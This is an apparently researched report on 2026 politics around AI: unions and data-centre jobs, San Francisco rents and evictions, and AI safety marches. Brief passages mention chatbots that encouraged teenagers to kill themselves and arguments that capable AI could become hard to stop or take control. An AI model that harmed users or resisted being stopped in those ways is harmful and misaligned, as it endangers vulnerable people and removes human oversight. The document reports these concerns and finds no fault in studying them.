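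Local people gain less. For Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a large data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. This is fairer than a comparison with the rest of the country, because developers choose places that are already growing. They found a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county and no change in wages. Their data end in 2024, so they include few of the giant AI campuses now being built. A separate study in Fortune (2026) found strong effects on other local employment in metropolitan counties but very little in many rural ones, where much of the local opposition is. Even the construction wages may leave the area, because electricians often travel from project to project, as the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* points out.

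Members of an electricians' union need a next project and will travel for it. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers without a project are "basically on unemployment". *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports union officials' estimates that data centres provide at least 40% of the hours worked by building-trades members in central Ohio and at least half of those worked by Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) around Washington, D.C. A boilermakers' local in south-western Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after taking none for four years. There is little other work to fall back on, as private non-residential construction spending, excluding data centres, was down nearly 8% in June 2026 from a year earlier.

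### The building trades' alliance with technology companies

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. NABTU promised to co-operate on apprenticeships, labour standards, "policy development" and "project entitlement", which means getting planning approval. OpenAI committed $1.5 million to training and recruitment, according to the contractors' association GBCA. That sum is small compared with a year's wages for 2,500 workers, and the unions gained mainly from the work itself. In April, NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) said that its members would build the Michigan campus, the first data centre under the partnership.

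Other companies have made similar arrangements. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed training programme for electricians. Microsoft offered free AI courses to millions of construction workers, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026).

The companies get political help from unions. Union representatives are sometimes the only people in a packed council meeting who speak for a project. "It's helpful to have us in the room," Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law. Levy reports that unions lobbied against Maine's moratorium, against proposed standards in Illinois that included making data centres supply their own energy, and against ending a sales-tax exemption in Virginia. Brookings says the exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth struggled to win fellow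 Democrats' support for her bill to regulate data centres because unions backed a rival bill that she thought was weaker.

In September 2026 the alliance became a formal organisation, the American Infrastructure Alliance. It has money from OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data-centre operator QTS, and the backing of the IBEW and four other construction unions, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). It plans campaigns in seven states, from Texas to Pennsylvania, to persuade officials to set standards for data centres in 2027 instead of banning them. Its own poll in Ohio found that 67% of people had an unfavourable view of data centres and 18% a favourable one, but that opinion reversed when developers pledged low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The sponsors had an interest in that result, but it fits the pattern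 in Howell, where most objections were to things a developer could in principle fix or pay for.

### The AFL-CIO's position

Other union leaders seemed to be moving the opposite way in April 2026, when they joined Bernie Sanders at a press conference. Sanders wanted their help in winning a federal moratorium on data centres. Axios reported that Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", and that Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, who has campaigned for a 32-hour week, said the working class had to get its fair share of the profits.

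Bloomberg Law found that of the half-dozen or so leaders from AFL-CIO unions who stood with Sanders, only Brown of the nurses and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly backed a slowdown. The nurses' union endorsed his bill, but Nelson's union had not formally done so by June. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, later said of the event, "We did not call for the moratorium", and said her union was deferring to the AFL-CIO.

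The teachers' federation accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an AI training centre in New York, according to Truthout. There is no public evidence that the money affected its position on the moratorium, and one of its affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, endorsed the moratorium.

The AFL-CIO settled its policy at its convention in Minneapolis that June, a month after the IBEW had told its members to lobby Congress against any ban. In *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), the federation demanded that companies build and run data centres with union labour, disclose more about them, and pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs, but it did not call for a moratorium. Several leaders, including Chrissy Lynch, who heads the federation in Massachusetts, made clear they opposed one, according to Axios' *Unions prepare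 for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

The resolution is much more critical of AI in the workplace. It accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of recklessly releasing untested technology and calls for laws on surveillance, discrimination and automated management. It says that working people should decide "how and whether" AI is developed. The word "whether" leaves room for a pause, but none of the resolution's eight principles calls on a government to slow AI down.

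Shuler has called the choice between construction jobs and communities a false one. The compromise is coherent as policy, since a government could both require union labour on building sites and restrict AI in offices. Nelson thought the resolution fell short, and wanted all the unions in one room to discuss how AI was affecting each industry. By late October the federation was pressing states to stop employers using AI to watch workers and to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, while the electricians and plumbers were campaigning alongside OpenAI. The AFL-CIO got through earlier disputes over climate policy, but Vachon expects this one to be harder "because the actual technology is the threat".

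### Lerner's case and the building trades' answer

Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign that organised more than 100,000 workers in the 1980s and 1990s, thinks the federation should stop trying to balance the two sides. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions grow when they are part of something larger than themselves, and that opposition to data centres is one of the broadest popular movements in recent history. He warns that unions will lose the chance to recruit from the movement if they stay out of it or fight it.

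He also argues that the boom is bad for the building trades. About 80% of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, most under master contracts that set terms across many employers. Now 11% do. As the unions shrank, they came to rely on agreements covering single large projects. The projects pay well, so union members move to them, and non-union firms take over the work of building schools, shops and offices. Lerner says this happened in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s, when union members went to build the city's Metro. When that project ended, non-union firms were doing the ordinary work.

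Lerner's history is a serious warning, but it fits 2026 imperfectly. Other building work has shrunk, so many electricians on data-centre sites would otherwise be out of work. The boom is also bringing in new members as well as moving existing ones around, and NABTU had record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025. Whether the new members stay depends on how long the boom lasts and what else there is to build afterwards, and nobody knows either.

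Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26 made the trades' case in *The New York Times* in August 2026, comparing data centres to Roman aqueducts. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers and pipefitters, was more defensive, telling Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built", presumably by non-union labour. He may be right about one union and one site. It is harder to believe that the unions' lobbying makes no difference, because companies value it precisely when a project or a law is in doubt.

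Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades, says residents should ask the companies for what they need, such as changes to the plans or millions of dollars for schools, rather than just refusing. That could satisfy someone worried about noise or taxes, but Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, objects to the technology that data centres make possible. In September 2026 he replied to Slaiman that labour should unite against building them for that reason. Turner's members work in offices and would bear the job losses he has in mind, while Slaiman's would lose work as soon as a moratorium began.

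That difference in timing is the main reason appeals to solidarity have not persuaded the building trades. To win them over, a coalition would probably have to offer other work, some of which might come from the larger electricity grid the AFL-CIO has called for. Jacobin argues that companies need the construction unions more as the public turns against data centres, so the unions could demand concessions on AI safety, job protection and profits in return for their help. So far, their public discussions of safety with OpenAI have been about building sites.

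### Hollywood and SB 1047

Hollywood's unions have won more from employers on AI than most others, and one of them has supported a law aimed at catastrophic risk. About 11,500 screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023. Under their contract, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot make writers use it and must tell them when they are given AI-generated material. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for almost four months and won a rule that studios must get a performer's consent, and pay the performer, to create and use a digital replica. The union got notice and a chance to bargain over wholly synthetic performers. Some members thought that far too weak, and 22% of those who voted rejected the deal.

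The strikers were defending their work and their likenesses, and they did not need to believe in superintelligence to take part. The contracts limit how studios use AI but do not restrict the companies that develop it, which were not part of the negotiations. A union can bargain only with its members' employers, so it has to seek legislation if it wants a say in how AI is developed.

In September 2024, SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. It also protected employees who reported dangers. More than 100 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures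 signed a separate letter supporting the bill.

SAG-AFTRA gave SB 1047 real support even though the bill would not have changed the union's contracts. But the union risked little by doing so, because none of its members stood to lose work if the bill passed. That same month Newsom signed two laws the union had sought on digital replicas, then vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

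### Labour scepticism about extinction

The labour and technology writer Brian Merchant thinks that talk of extinction alienates part of the labour left. His book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) is about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines because factory owners were using them to cut wages and replace skilled labour. People who see AI as a continuation of that struggle want to know who owns the machines and who gets the profits. To them, a warning that the machines might kill everyone can sound like a change of subject, or like an advertisement for the product's power. Mills Rodrigo, even while arguing that unions should oppose AI more firmly, lists mass job loss as a favourite prediction of industry leaders "alongside it curing cancer and killing us all".

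The AFL-CIO's resolution has some of the same tone, dismissing "false, utopian visions" of AI and calling the technologies "often fundamentally flawed", yet it also says that AI is already threatening jobs. Both can be true, since a hospital might replace a nurse's judgment with a worse system because it is cheaper. A unionist can therefore oppose AI because it does the job badly, whereas the fear of losing control of AI depends on it becoming very good at nearly everything.

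Safety advocates have a reasonable answer to the charge that warnings about AI are a way to market it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they wanted people to focus on how dangerous their products are. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Alan Turing suggested in 1951, decades before companies sold chatbots, that machines might eventually take control.

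They also argue that AI differs from earlier machines such as the loom. A loom did one task, and displaced weavers could look for work that looms couldn't do. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do almost any job. A system that could run a business without employees would need to plan, use computers and persuade people, and those same abilities would make it hard to stop. A union that believes the companies' forecasts about jobs therefore has some reason to believe the warnings about control, even without the argument that people without work would lose the power to resist.

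This reply works best on people who already expect AI to replace most workers. It does little to persuade a nurse who thinks the hospital's software is no good. Merchant's observation about how extinction talk sounds to the labour left could also hold even if the safety advocates are right about the risk. Union officers, meanwhile, answer to members who want protection in the next contract. Some on the labour left do mention the larger fear. Lerner cites the warnings of "some experts and safety researchers" about humanity itself, but only in a single aside, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it. Co-operation has been easiest where the groups did not have to agree about extinction. In May 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute joined the AFL-CIO in signing a letter to Congress that was about workers' rights and did not mention extinction, published in the Economic Policy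 Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

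## Rents and evictions in San Francisco's AI boom

Tenants have less in common with the AI safety movement than trade unions do, because unions worry about what AI can do. Tenants in San Francisco worry that the people who build AI can afford higher rents, and they would have much the same complaint if the city's newly rich companies were in another industry.

### Rents and house prices

Advertised rents have risen faster in San Francisco than in any other large American city. The median one-bedroom apartment on the listings site Zumper cost a record $4,430 a month in October 2026, 26.2% more than a year earlier, according to La Vie Zine's *San Francisco rents soar 26% to record heights* (2026). The national median rose by 0.5%. At the start of 2026, Zumper had reported an annual rise of 16.1% in San Francisco, which was already the largest in its records for the city.

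Other companies' figures are lower. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) found that the citywide median rose 16.9% in the year to May 2026, and CoStar Group's *Apartments.com Releases Multifamily Rent Growth Report for November 2026* (2026) gives 12.9% for the year to November. Yardi Matrix's *San Francisco Multifamily Market Report* (2026) found a rise of only 1.9% during 2025. The figures differ partly because the companies count different homes. SFist (2026) notes that Zumper's data come mainly from newer, larger buildings. Apartment List follows the same apartments over time, which should make its figures more reliable. It found a rise of 6.3% across the wider metropolitan area, so measures that include the suburbs will tend to be lower. Advertised rents in the city itself have probably risen by between an eighth and a quarter in a year.

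Most existing tenants have not had increases like that. The city's Rent Ordinance limits annual increases in many occupied apartments, and California caps annual increases in most of the others at 10% or less, though new buildings are exempt from the state cap for 15 years. People who move face the full increase, including anyone who has just lost a rent-controlled home.

People trying to buy a home face similar competition. A technology banker told Michigan Public (*AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, 2026) that he reached one viewing two minutes after it opened and found ten people there. Some mansions have drawn as many as 50 offers, and buyers with $25 million in cash have lost out. These examples come from the expensive end of the market, so they are a poor guide to the price of a typical home.

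### The 44% rise in eviction notices

San Francisco landlords filed 1,488 eviction notices between March 2025 and February 2026, up 44% from 1,033 in the previous twelve months, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *2025-2026 Rent Board Annual Report on Eviction Notices* (2026). Mission Local (2026) reported in September 2026 that notices had risen 44% over the past year, but that figure covers the year ending in February.

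Of the 1,488 notices, 415 were for unpaid rent, which landlords do not have to file. Excluding these hardly changes the result, since the remaining notices rose by 43%, from 749 to 1,073. More than 90% of that increase came from notices for breaking a rental agreement, which more than doubled from 151 to 331, and notices for causing a nuisance, which rose from 288 to 405.

Both categories depend heavily on a landlord's account of what a tenant did. In an interview for *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101* (Alvarado, 2026), Ora Prochovnick of the Eviction Defense Collaborative, a charity that defends tenants in court, called some of the nuisance cases "very bogus". Prochovnick represents tenants, but their behaviour is unlikely to have got so much worse in a single year. Some landlords were probably looking harder for a reason to evict.

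Many eviction notices never lead to an eviction, and many tenants leave without a formal notice. The Frisc (2026) compared the Rent Board's count of notices with the numbers of eviction lawsuits and "lockouts", in which a sheriff's deputy physically removes a tenant. All three rose in 2025. The San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions* gives a later figure for notices.

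| Measure | Earlier period | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction notices filed | 920 (2024) | 1,495 | More than 1,000 by 10 September |
| Eviction lawsuits | About 3,070 (July 2023 to June 2024) | 3,654 | 1,762 by 26 June |
| Sheriff's lockouts | 819 (2024) | 924 | 436 by the end of June |

Eviction lawsuits and lockouts both ran slightly below their 2025 pace in the first half of 2026. Notices ran at about the 2025 rate, assuming the mayor's figure of "more than 1,000" was not well over 1,000. Evictions therefore appear to have levelled off just as rents began to rise faster. They may lag behind rents. Part of the 2025 increase may also have been a return to normal after a pandemic ban on many evictions, in which case AI would explain less of it. Landlords filed 2,173 notices in 2016, long before the AI boom, and 745 in 2023.

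The biggest unknown is evictions for unpaid rent, which the city does not track, though Prochovnick estimates that they make up more than 70% of all evictions. Landlords filed an average of 14 notices a month for unpaid rent in 2024 and 49 a month in the first eight months of 2025, according to Mission Local (2025). The Rent Board's monthly figures then show a fall to 23 in February 2026. Because filing is optional, these changes may reflect how often landlords file as much as how many tenants fall behind on rent.

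### How AI salaries and shares could raise rents

AI companies are expanding in San Francisco while the wider technology industry calls its staff back to the office, so more well-paid people want to live nearby. In June 2026, only 2.2% of apartments in the city's multi-unit buildings were vacant and available, compared with 3.4% in New York and 6.5% in Chicago. The newcomers therefore have to outbid other people, some of whom are also well off. Maxwell (2026), in an SFist article about technology workers outbid by AI staff, describes a couple with a joint income well into the mid-six figures who spent three months searching for a home. Couples like them then try for cheaper apartments, where they outbid people who earn less, and those rents rise too.

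Share wealth adds to this. Many AI staff own part of their company, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public had already made some of them rich by the summer of 2026. They can pay cash for a house, and the people they outbid keep renting. More of this money may follow, because Anthropic filed for its listing only in late October and staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

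San Francisco's rent rules give landlords a reason to want long-standing tenants gone, because a landlord can raise a sitting tenant's rent only slowly but can charge a new tenant anything. Suppose a tenant pays $2,500 a month for a typical one-bedroom apartment. In October 2025, when Zumper's median rent was about $3,510, the landlord would have gained roughly $1,010 a month by replacing that tenant. A year later, after market rents had risen by about a quarter, the gain would have been $1,930, nearly twice as much.

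Each of these steps is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the rise AI caused. The case that AI raised rents rests mainly on timing and place, since rents jumped as the companies grew and jumped most in the city where many of them have their offices. KTVU's *Rent for one-bedroom apartments in this Bay Area city jumped 18%* (2026) quotes a Zumper report that attributes the surge partly to AI hiring and partly to the general return to the office.

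Part of the increase in rents was also a recovery from the pandemic. Rents in San Francisco fell steeply in 2020 and 2021, according to RealPage's *San Francisco Apartment Market Leads the Nation for Rent Growth*. CoStar's *San Francisco multifamily rent growth resumed positive trajectory in December* (2026) notes that they were falling again at the end of 2023, when many apartments stood empty. Recovery is a weaker explanation for 2026, when rents set new records in Zumper's figures.

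### Too few homes or too much inequality

Economists and property analysts mostly blame the jump in rents on a shortage of homes. San Francisco gained a net 2,669 homes in 2025, about a quarter fewer than its ten-year average of 3,622. That shortfall of about 950 homes is small compared with the city's nearly 260,000 renting households, so one slow year of building could not have caused the jump by itself. Demand must also have risen sharply, and after years of slow building the city had almost no empty homes to absorb it.

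Comparisons with other cities support this view. CoStar News' *Two tech hubs, two trends* (2026) reports that a glut of new apartments pushed rents down in Austin, Texas, another technology centre, while AI jobs pushed them up in San Francisco. In the year to January 2026, rents rose 13% in San Francisco and fell 1.8% in Los Angeles, and The Real Deal's *SF rents up 13% as LA prices fall* (2026) names supply as one of the main reasons. Neither comparison isolates the effect of supply, because San Francisco also had much more AI hiring than the other two cities.

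In *How SF's AI Boom Could Sideline Downtown Housing*, Brinklow (2026) reports that the AI boom has revived demand for offices so strongly that they could displace homes planned for the city centre. City officials say they still want the homes, but taxes on commercial property help pay for public services.

Tenant groups and some academics gave Alvarado a different account, citing causes such as unequal pay, the city's dependence on one industry and the treatment of housing as an investment. Some of them want the city to build more subsidised homes and protect tenants better instead of encouraging more apartments at market rents. Their impatience with market-rate building is understandable, because a household that spends 30% of its income on rent would need about $177,000 a year to afford Zumper's median one-bedroom. A new apartment at that price doesn't directly help a cleaner or a teaching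 assistant.

New housing could still help tenants indirectly, by housing a software engineer who would otherwise have outbid them for an older place. The tenant groups' account also does not easily explain why landlords in Austin, who presumably want profit as much as those in California, had to cut rents to fill apartments. The groups have a stronger argument that construction is too slow. San Francisco's chief economist projected that even a major rezoning was unlikely to produce the 82,000 homes that California wants from the city by 2031, in a report covered by KQED (2025). A tenant with an eviction notice needs help within weeks. Rent protections can provide it, though they do little for people who have yet to find a home.

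Complaints about landlords' pricing software are more directly about technology. RealPage, which publishes rent data, also sells software that recommends rents to landlords. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has accused the company of making it harder for people to keep their homes, and some officials say its product stifles competition that would otherwise lower rents. RealPage blames the housing shortage. KQED reported that several Californian cities have banned such software, but these bans would not slow the development of more capable AI.

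### What tenants ask for and what a pause would give them

San Francisco's tenant groups have directed their main demands at landlords and City Hall, with some success. The San Francisco Anti-Displacement Coalition, an alliance of tenant organisations, helped write a law that took effect in February 2026 and protects people whose homes are demolished or heavily renovated. The coalition also worked with Supervisor Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's legislature, on a proposal to stop landlords from evicting tenants who owe less than about a month's rent.

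On 10 September, Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" and included Fielder's proposal in a package of six ordinances. He also proposed $3 million more for free lawyers, which would give full representation to 400 households, and a 25% increase in payments to tenants whose landlords take their buildings off the rental market. Another ordinance would set a combined limit of 10% a year on charges for building improvements and "banked" rent increases, which landlords save up over several years and impose all at once.

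Meg Heisler, the coalition's policy director, called the package incomplete. She told Mission Local that many tenants leave before a case reaches court, often because a landlord has pressed them to accept a lump sum too small to rehouse them in the city. She also wanted action on the other fees and charges that landlords pass on to tenants. None of these demands involves AI companies. The mayor's plan gives private employers a small role in publicising tenants' rights.

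That same month, Michaël Trazzi appealed to the city to enforce a pause on AI development. Both campaigns lobbied the same officials about the same industry, but neither proposal would do much for the other's supporters. A cap on banked rent increases would not make a powerful AI system safer, and companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, so their staff would keep their salaries and most of their neighbours' problems would remain.

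A pause might still lower rents if it made companies hire fewer people or caused their share prices to collapse. That relief would depend on a local slump in which some tenants would lose their jobs. A pause that applied only in San Francisco could also lower rents by driving the companies elsewhere, but they would still pose the same existential risk.

The campaigns also attract people in different circumstances. In June 2026 long-term tenants of a 16-unit building on Nob Hill formed a union to fight evictions there (Wong, 2026, *Fighting Evictions, Nob Hill Apartment Building Tenants Unionize*). In July hundreds of people marched past the AI companies' offices with banners calling for a pause and an end to the AI race (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Some of the people who worry most about AI work for the companies whose salaries are pushing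 up rents, and a tenant facing eviction could reasonably see them as part of the problem.

A tax on AI companies or their shareholders that paid for housing would at least give tenants a demand aimed at the industry. But it would be hard to reconcile with a pause in AI development, because a city that used the money to keep people in their homes would lose it if the industry shrank. This would be a local example of the dependence on AI revenue that worries safety advocates.

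## AI safety marches that invited other causes

AI safety groups held one large march in London in 2026 and a series of marches in San Francisco. Each time they had to decide how far to include people with other complaints about AI. PauseAI shared its London march with a group that cares mainly about present harms. Stop the AI Race, which organised the San Francisco marches, began with a single demand aimed at company staff, but by November it had an environmental campaigner on its stage.

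### London, 28 February

PauseAI UK's main partner was Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group a few months old. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, they want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI is developed. In these assemblies, members of the public hear evidence and then decide on a policy. Two other groups helped to organise the march: Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies in general, and Mad Youth Organise, which says it fights "the corporations getting rich while we get sick".

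The partners kept their demands separate. PauseAI asked the chief executive of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", which meant promising to pause if every rival did so at the same time and independent auditors verified it. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as already agreeing, because he had told an interviewer he would support such a pause.

The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping for speeches. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk. One of them, Irina Tavera, also warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies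 with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time.

People in the crowd gave other reasons for coming. Many mentioned data centres and water. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against British data centres that weekend, supported the march. One of a trio of picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence said his main worry was being turned into a paperclip.

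Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, close to PauseAI's figure. Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including an indoor discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, gives the figure as "thousands", which no other account supports. Even 300 was a big increase for PauseAI, whose protest in London the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

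### Hazelden's complaint and the case for shared protests

Some of the people most worried about extinction disliked the mix of causes. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence, described his first protest in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) and called most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He heard one speaker attack monopolies, although no company has a monopoly on leading AI models, and another complain that nuclear reactors would power data centres, which he didn't think was a bad thing. A few speakers mentioned extinction, but he thought the general mood was "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

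Hazelden thought groups with deep disagreements should be able to work together where their interests overlapped, but he did not feel that the other side was co-operating with him. He liked the speech by Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global head, and said he might march with PauseAI again, though probably not if it shared the event with another group he disliked.

This is one man's account, and he admits that it is snarky. But he identified a real drawback of joining a mixed march, because marchers cannot choose which cause their presence counts towards. He would be glad he had gone if journalists reported a protest about extinction, but if they reported one against billionaires, he would have added to a crowd he disagreed with.

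Something similar happened in the discussion afterwards, when about a dozen tables each reported their concerns to the room. At Hazelden's table, three people were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things. Their spokesperson mentioned extinction first, but as one item in a long list, which didn't convey that it was the main concern of half the table. Another table reported that its members could all agree on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

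Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, had expected misgivings. In an online forum thread he started about the march beforehand, he wrote that most people in AI safety liked the idea of coalition protests until they had to work with groups that did not emphasise existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. As a precaution, he had kept the two groups' branding clearly distinct and given PauseAI its own sign-up page and demands.

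One person who replied to Miller thought the movement's main problem was getting people to understand what superintelligence would be. In this person's view, the policies that would help were drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the processors used for AI, and politicians could adopt them only if the people involved understood the danger fairly accurately. Talk of present harms would usually distract from that. The same person would have felt differently if a good, politically feasible policy already existed and needed only a big enough coalition to pass. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a policy exists. PauseAI thinks it has one, at least as a first step, so it wants a large coalition. Someone who thinks the public must first understand the problem will care more about what the speakers say.

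The organisers also argued for marching together. Fournes told the crowd that when people with so many different concerns all said "slow down", it might be time to listen. Lurken said that nobody had to choose between talking about present harms and talking about "less likely but very serious scenarios". A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to Hazelden that the march was for the general public, journalists and politicians, not for readers of a safety forum. The volunteer thought that numbers had gone up with little dilution, and that people worried about losing power to AI could be led to consider the risk of extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its own work, similarly calls job automation and autonomous weapons a "good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction.

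Nobody measured how much the other causes diluted the march's message. The volunteer and Hazelden watched the same event and came to opposite conclusions, and neither asked passers-by what they thought the march was about. Excluding partners would not have guaranteed a focused event. Another commenter recalled that the most talented speaker at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024 condemned AI companies' violence against Palestine.

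### Trazzi's narrow demand

Three weeks after the London march, Michaël Trazzi took a different approach in San Francisco. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he told Understanding AI. He wanted a request that the companies' leaders and employees could support. Stop The AI Race (2026) therefore advertised the 21 March protest as having "one demand", the conditional promise to pause. The marchers went to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

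Trazzi had made the same request on a smaller scale during his hunger strike. In September 2025 he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, sat outside Google DeepMind's office in London for two and a half weeks. They asked Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. They ended the strike for health reasons without getting the promise. Four months later, at the Davos conference, a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi counted this as a success and thought support from Google's employees had been crucial. In March he was mainly addressing Anthropic employees who had joined believing that the company would develop AI responsibly.

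The demand suited that audience. A chief executive who makes a conditional promise gives up nothing until every rival has made one too, and employees can ask for it without opposing their employer. The demand also leaves out how long a pause would last, which models it would cover and who would check, details that might divide its supporters. Its weakness is that a company can agree and then carry on as before until the condition is met.

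It is hard to tell how much the strategy achieved. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race both treated Hassabis's remark as progress on their own demand, but he might have given the same answer if neither had protested. Anthropic did move closer to the request. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic Institute post saying it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and there were systems to verify it. By mid-September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed slowing the race. The marchers may have contributed to this, but so may many other events that year.

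The march's demand was narrow, but not every speaker stuck to it. Several talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. Other speakers included David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who had helped organise the march, and Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley, had come from his son's sixth birthday party and teared up as he wondered aloud whether the boy would survive. Most of the people Understanding AI's reporter talked to were worried mainly about AI taking over and killing people.

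The crowd was mostly male and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and some of its signs were hard for outsiders to follow. One demanded a pause from anyone who was not "consistently candid", a reference to the OpenAI board's stated reason for briefly firing chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. The joke works for OpenAI's employees but probably means nothing to most people.

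### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April, three weeks after the march, somebody attacked Altman's San Francisco home during the night. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document in his backpack listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people over a separate attack on the house. They released both pending investigation, and neither had any reported connection to the first man.

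PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in and around AI safety also quickly condemned it. Reactions elsewhere were much more favourable. Reddit and Instagram users joked about the attack, many of those on Instagram under their full names, and one user asked how to contribute to a bail fund. Transformer compared this to the online admiration in 2024 for the suspect in the killing of a health-insurance executive. Brian Merchant thought the appeal went well beyond AI safety, because the story singled out billionaire AI executives as unusually powerful people whom democracy barely constrained.

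Transformer concluded from the case that the safety movement needs a broad coalition, partly to give angry people an alternative to attacking executives. The case only partly supports this. The suspect had already found an organisation that offered lawful protest, and his reported writings were about existential risk, not rents or electricity bills. A broader coalition might do more for the people who cheered, if it persuaded some of them to vote or go to a council meeting instead.

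A safety group might find itself marching with people who make such comments, although these came from individuals on social media, not from the unions or environmental organisations that safety groups have courted. People within the safety movement have also used inflammatory language. The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to destroy the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

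### San Francisco from July to November

Stop the AI Race planned its second march for 27 June but held it on 11 July. The group kept the same demand but wanted this to be the biggest march against the AI race so far. Hunter photographed the marchers, who had a marching band, crossing a drawbridge on the way from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's.

This time at least one supporter openly warned AI staff that they might not like some of the other protesters. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), told readers they would meet nurses, artists, climate advocates, people who cared about data centres' water use, people who never used AI and people worried about child safety. The post argued that none of them could say, as an AI company's own employee could, "I'm building them; and I'm still asking you to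 slow down." It also told people who shared Hazelden's worry that staying at home to avoid the noise would leave only the noise.

That argument depends on enough careful people turning up. One careful person in a crowd of hundreds changes very little, and speakers set the tone more than marchers do, as Hazelden noticed in London. But the San Francisco organisers chose both the demand and the speakers, so a worried engineer risked less there than at a march run jointly with another group.

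Torrez counted only about two dozen protesters at the next event, on 17 September, although it should have benefited from the news. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that the event followed Amodei's call for a slowdown and OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock-market listing. The organisers chose a Thursday morning to coincide with the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference.

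On Saturday 14 November the group held a more ambitious protest, calling on Presidents Trump and Xi to agree a treaty on AI development when they met at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in China. According to *Protest calls for AI treaty* (Middlebrook, 2026), more than 100 people marched two miles through San Francisco behind banners and a papier-mâché model of an American hand shaking a Chinese one. Members of PauseAI and Stop AI joined them, and Stop the AI Race organised similar marches in other cities and countries.

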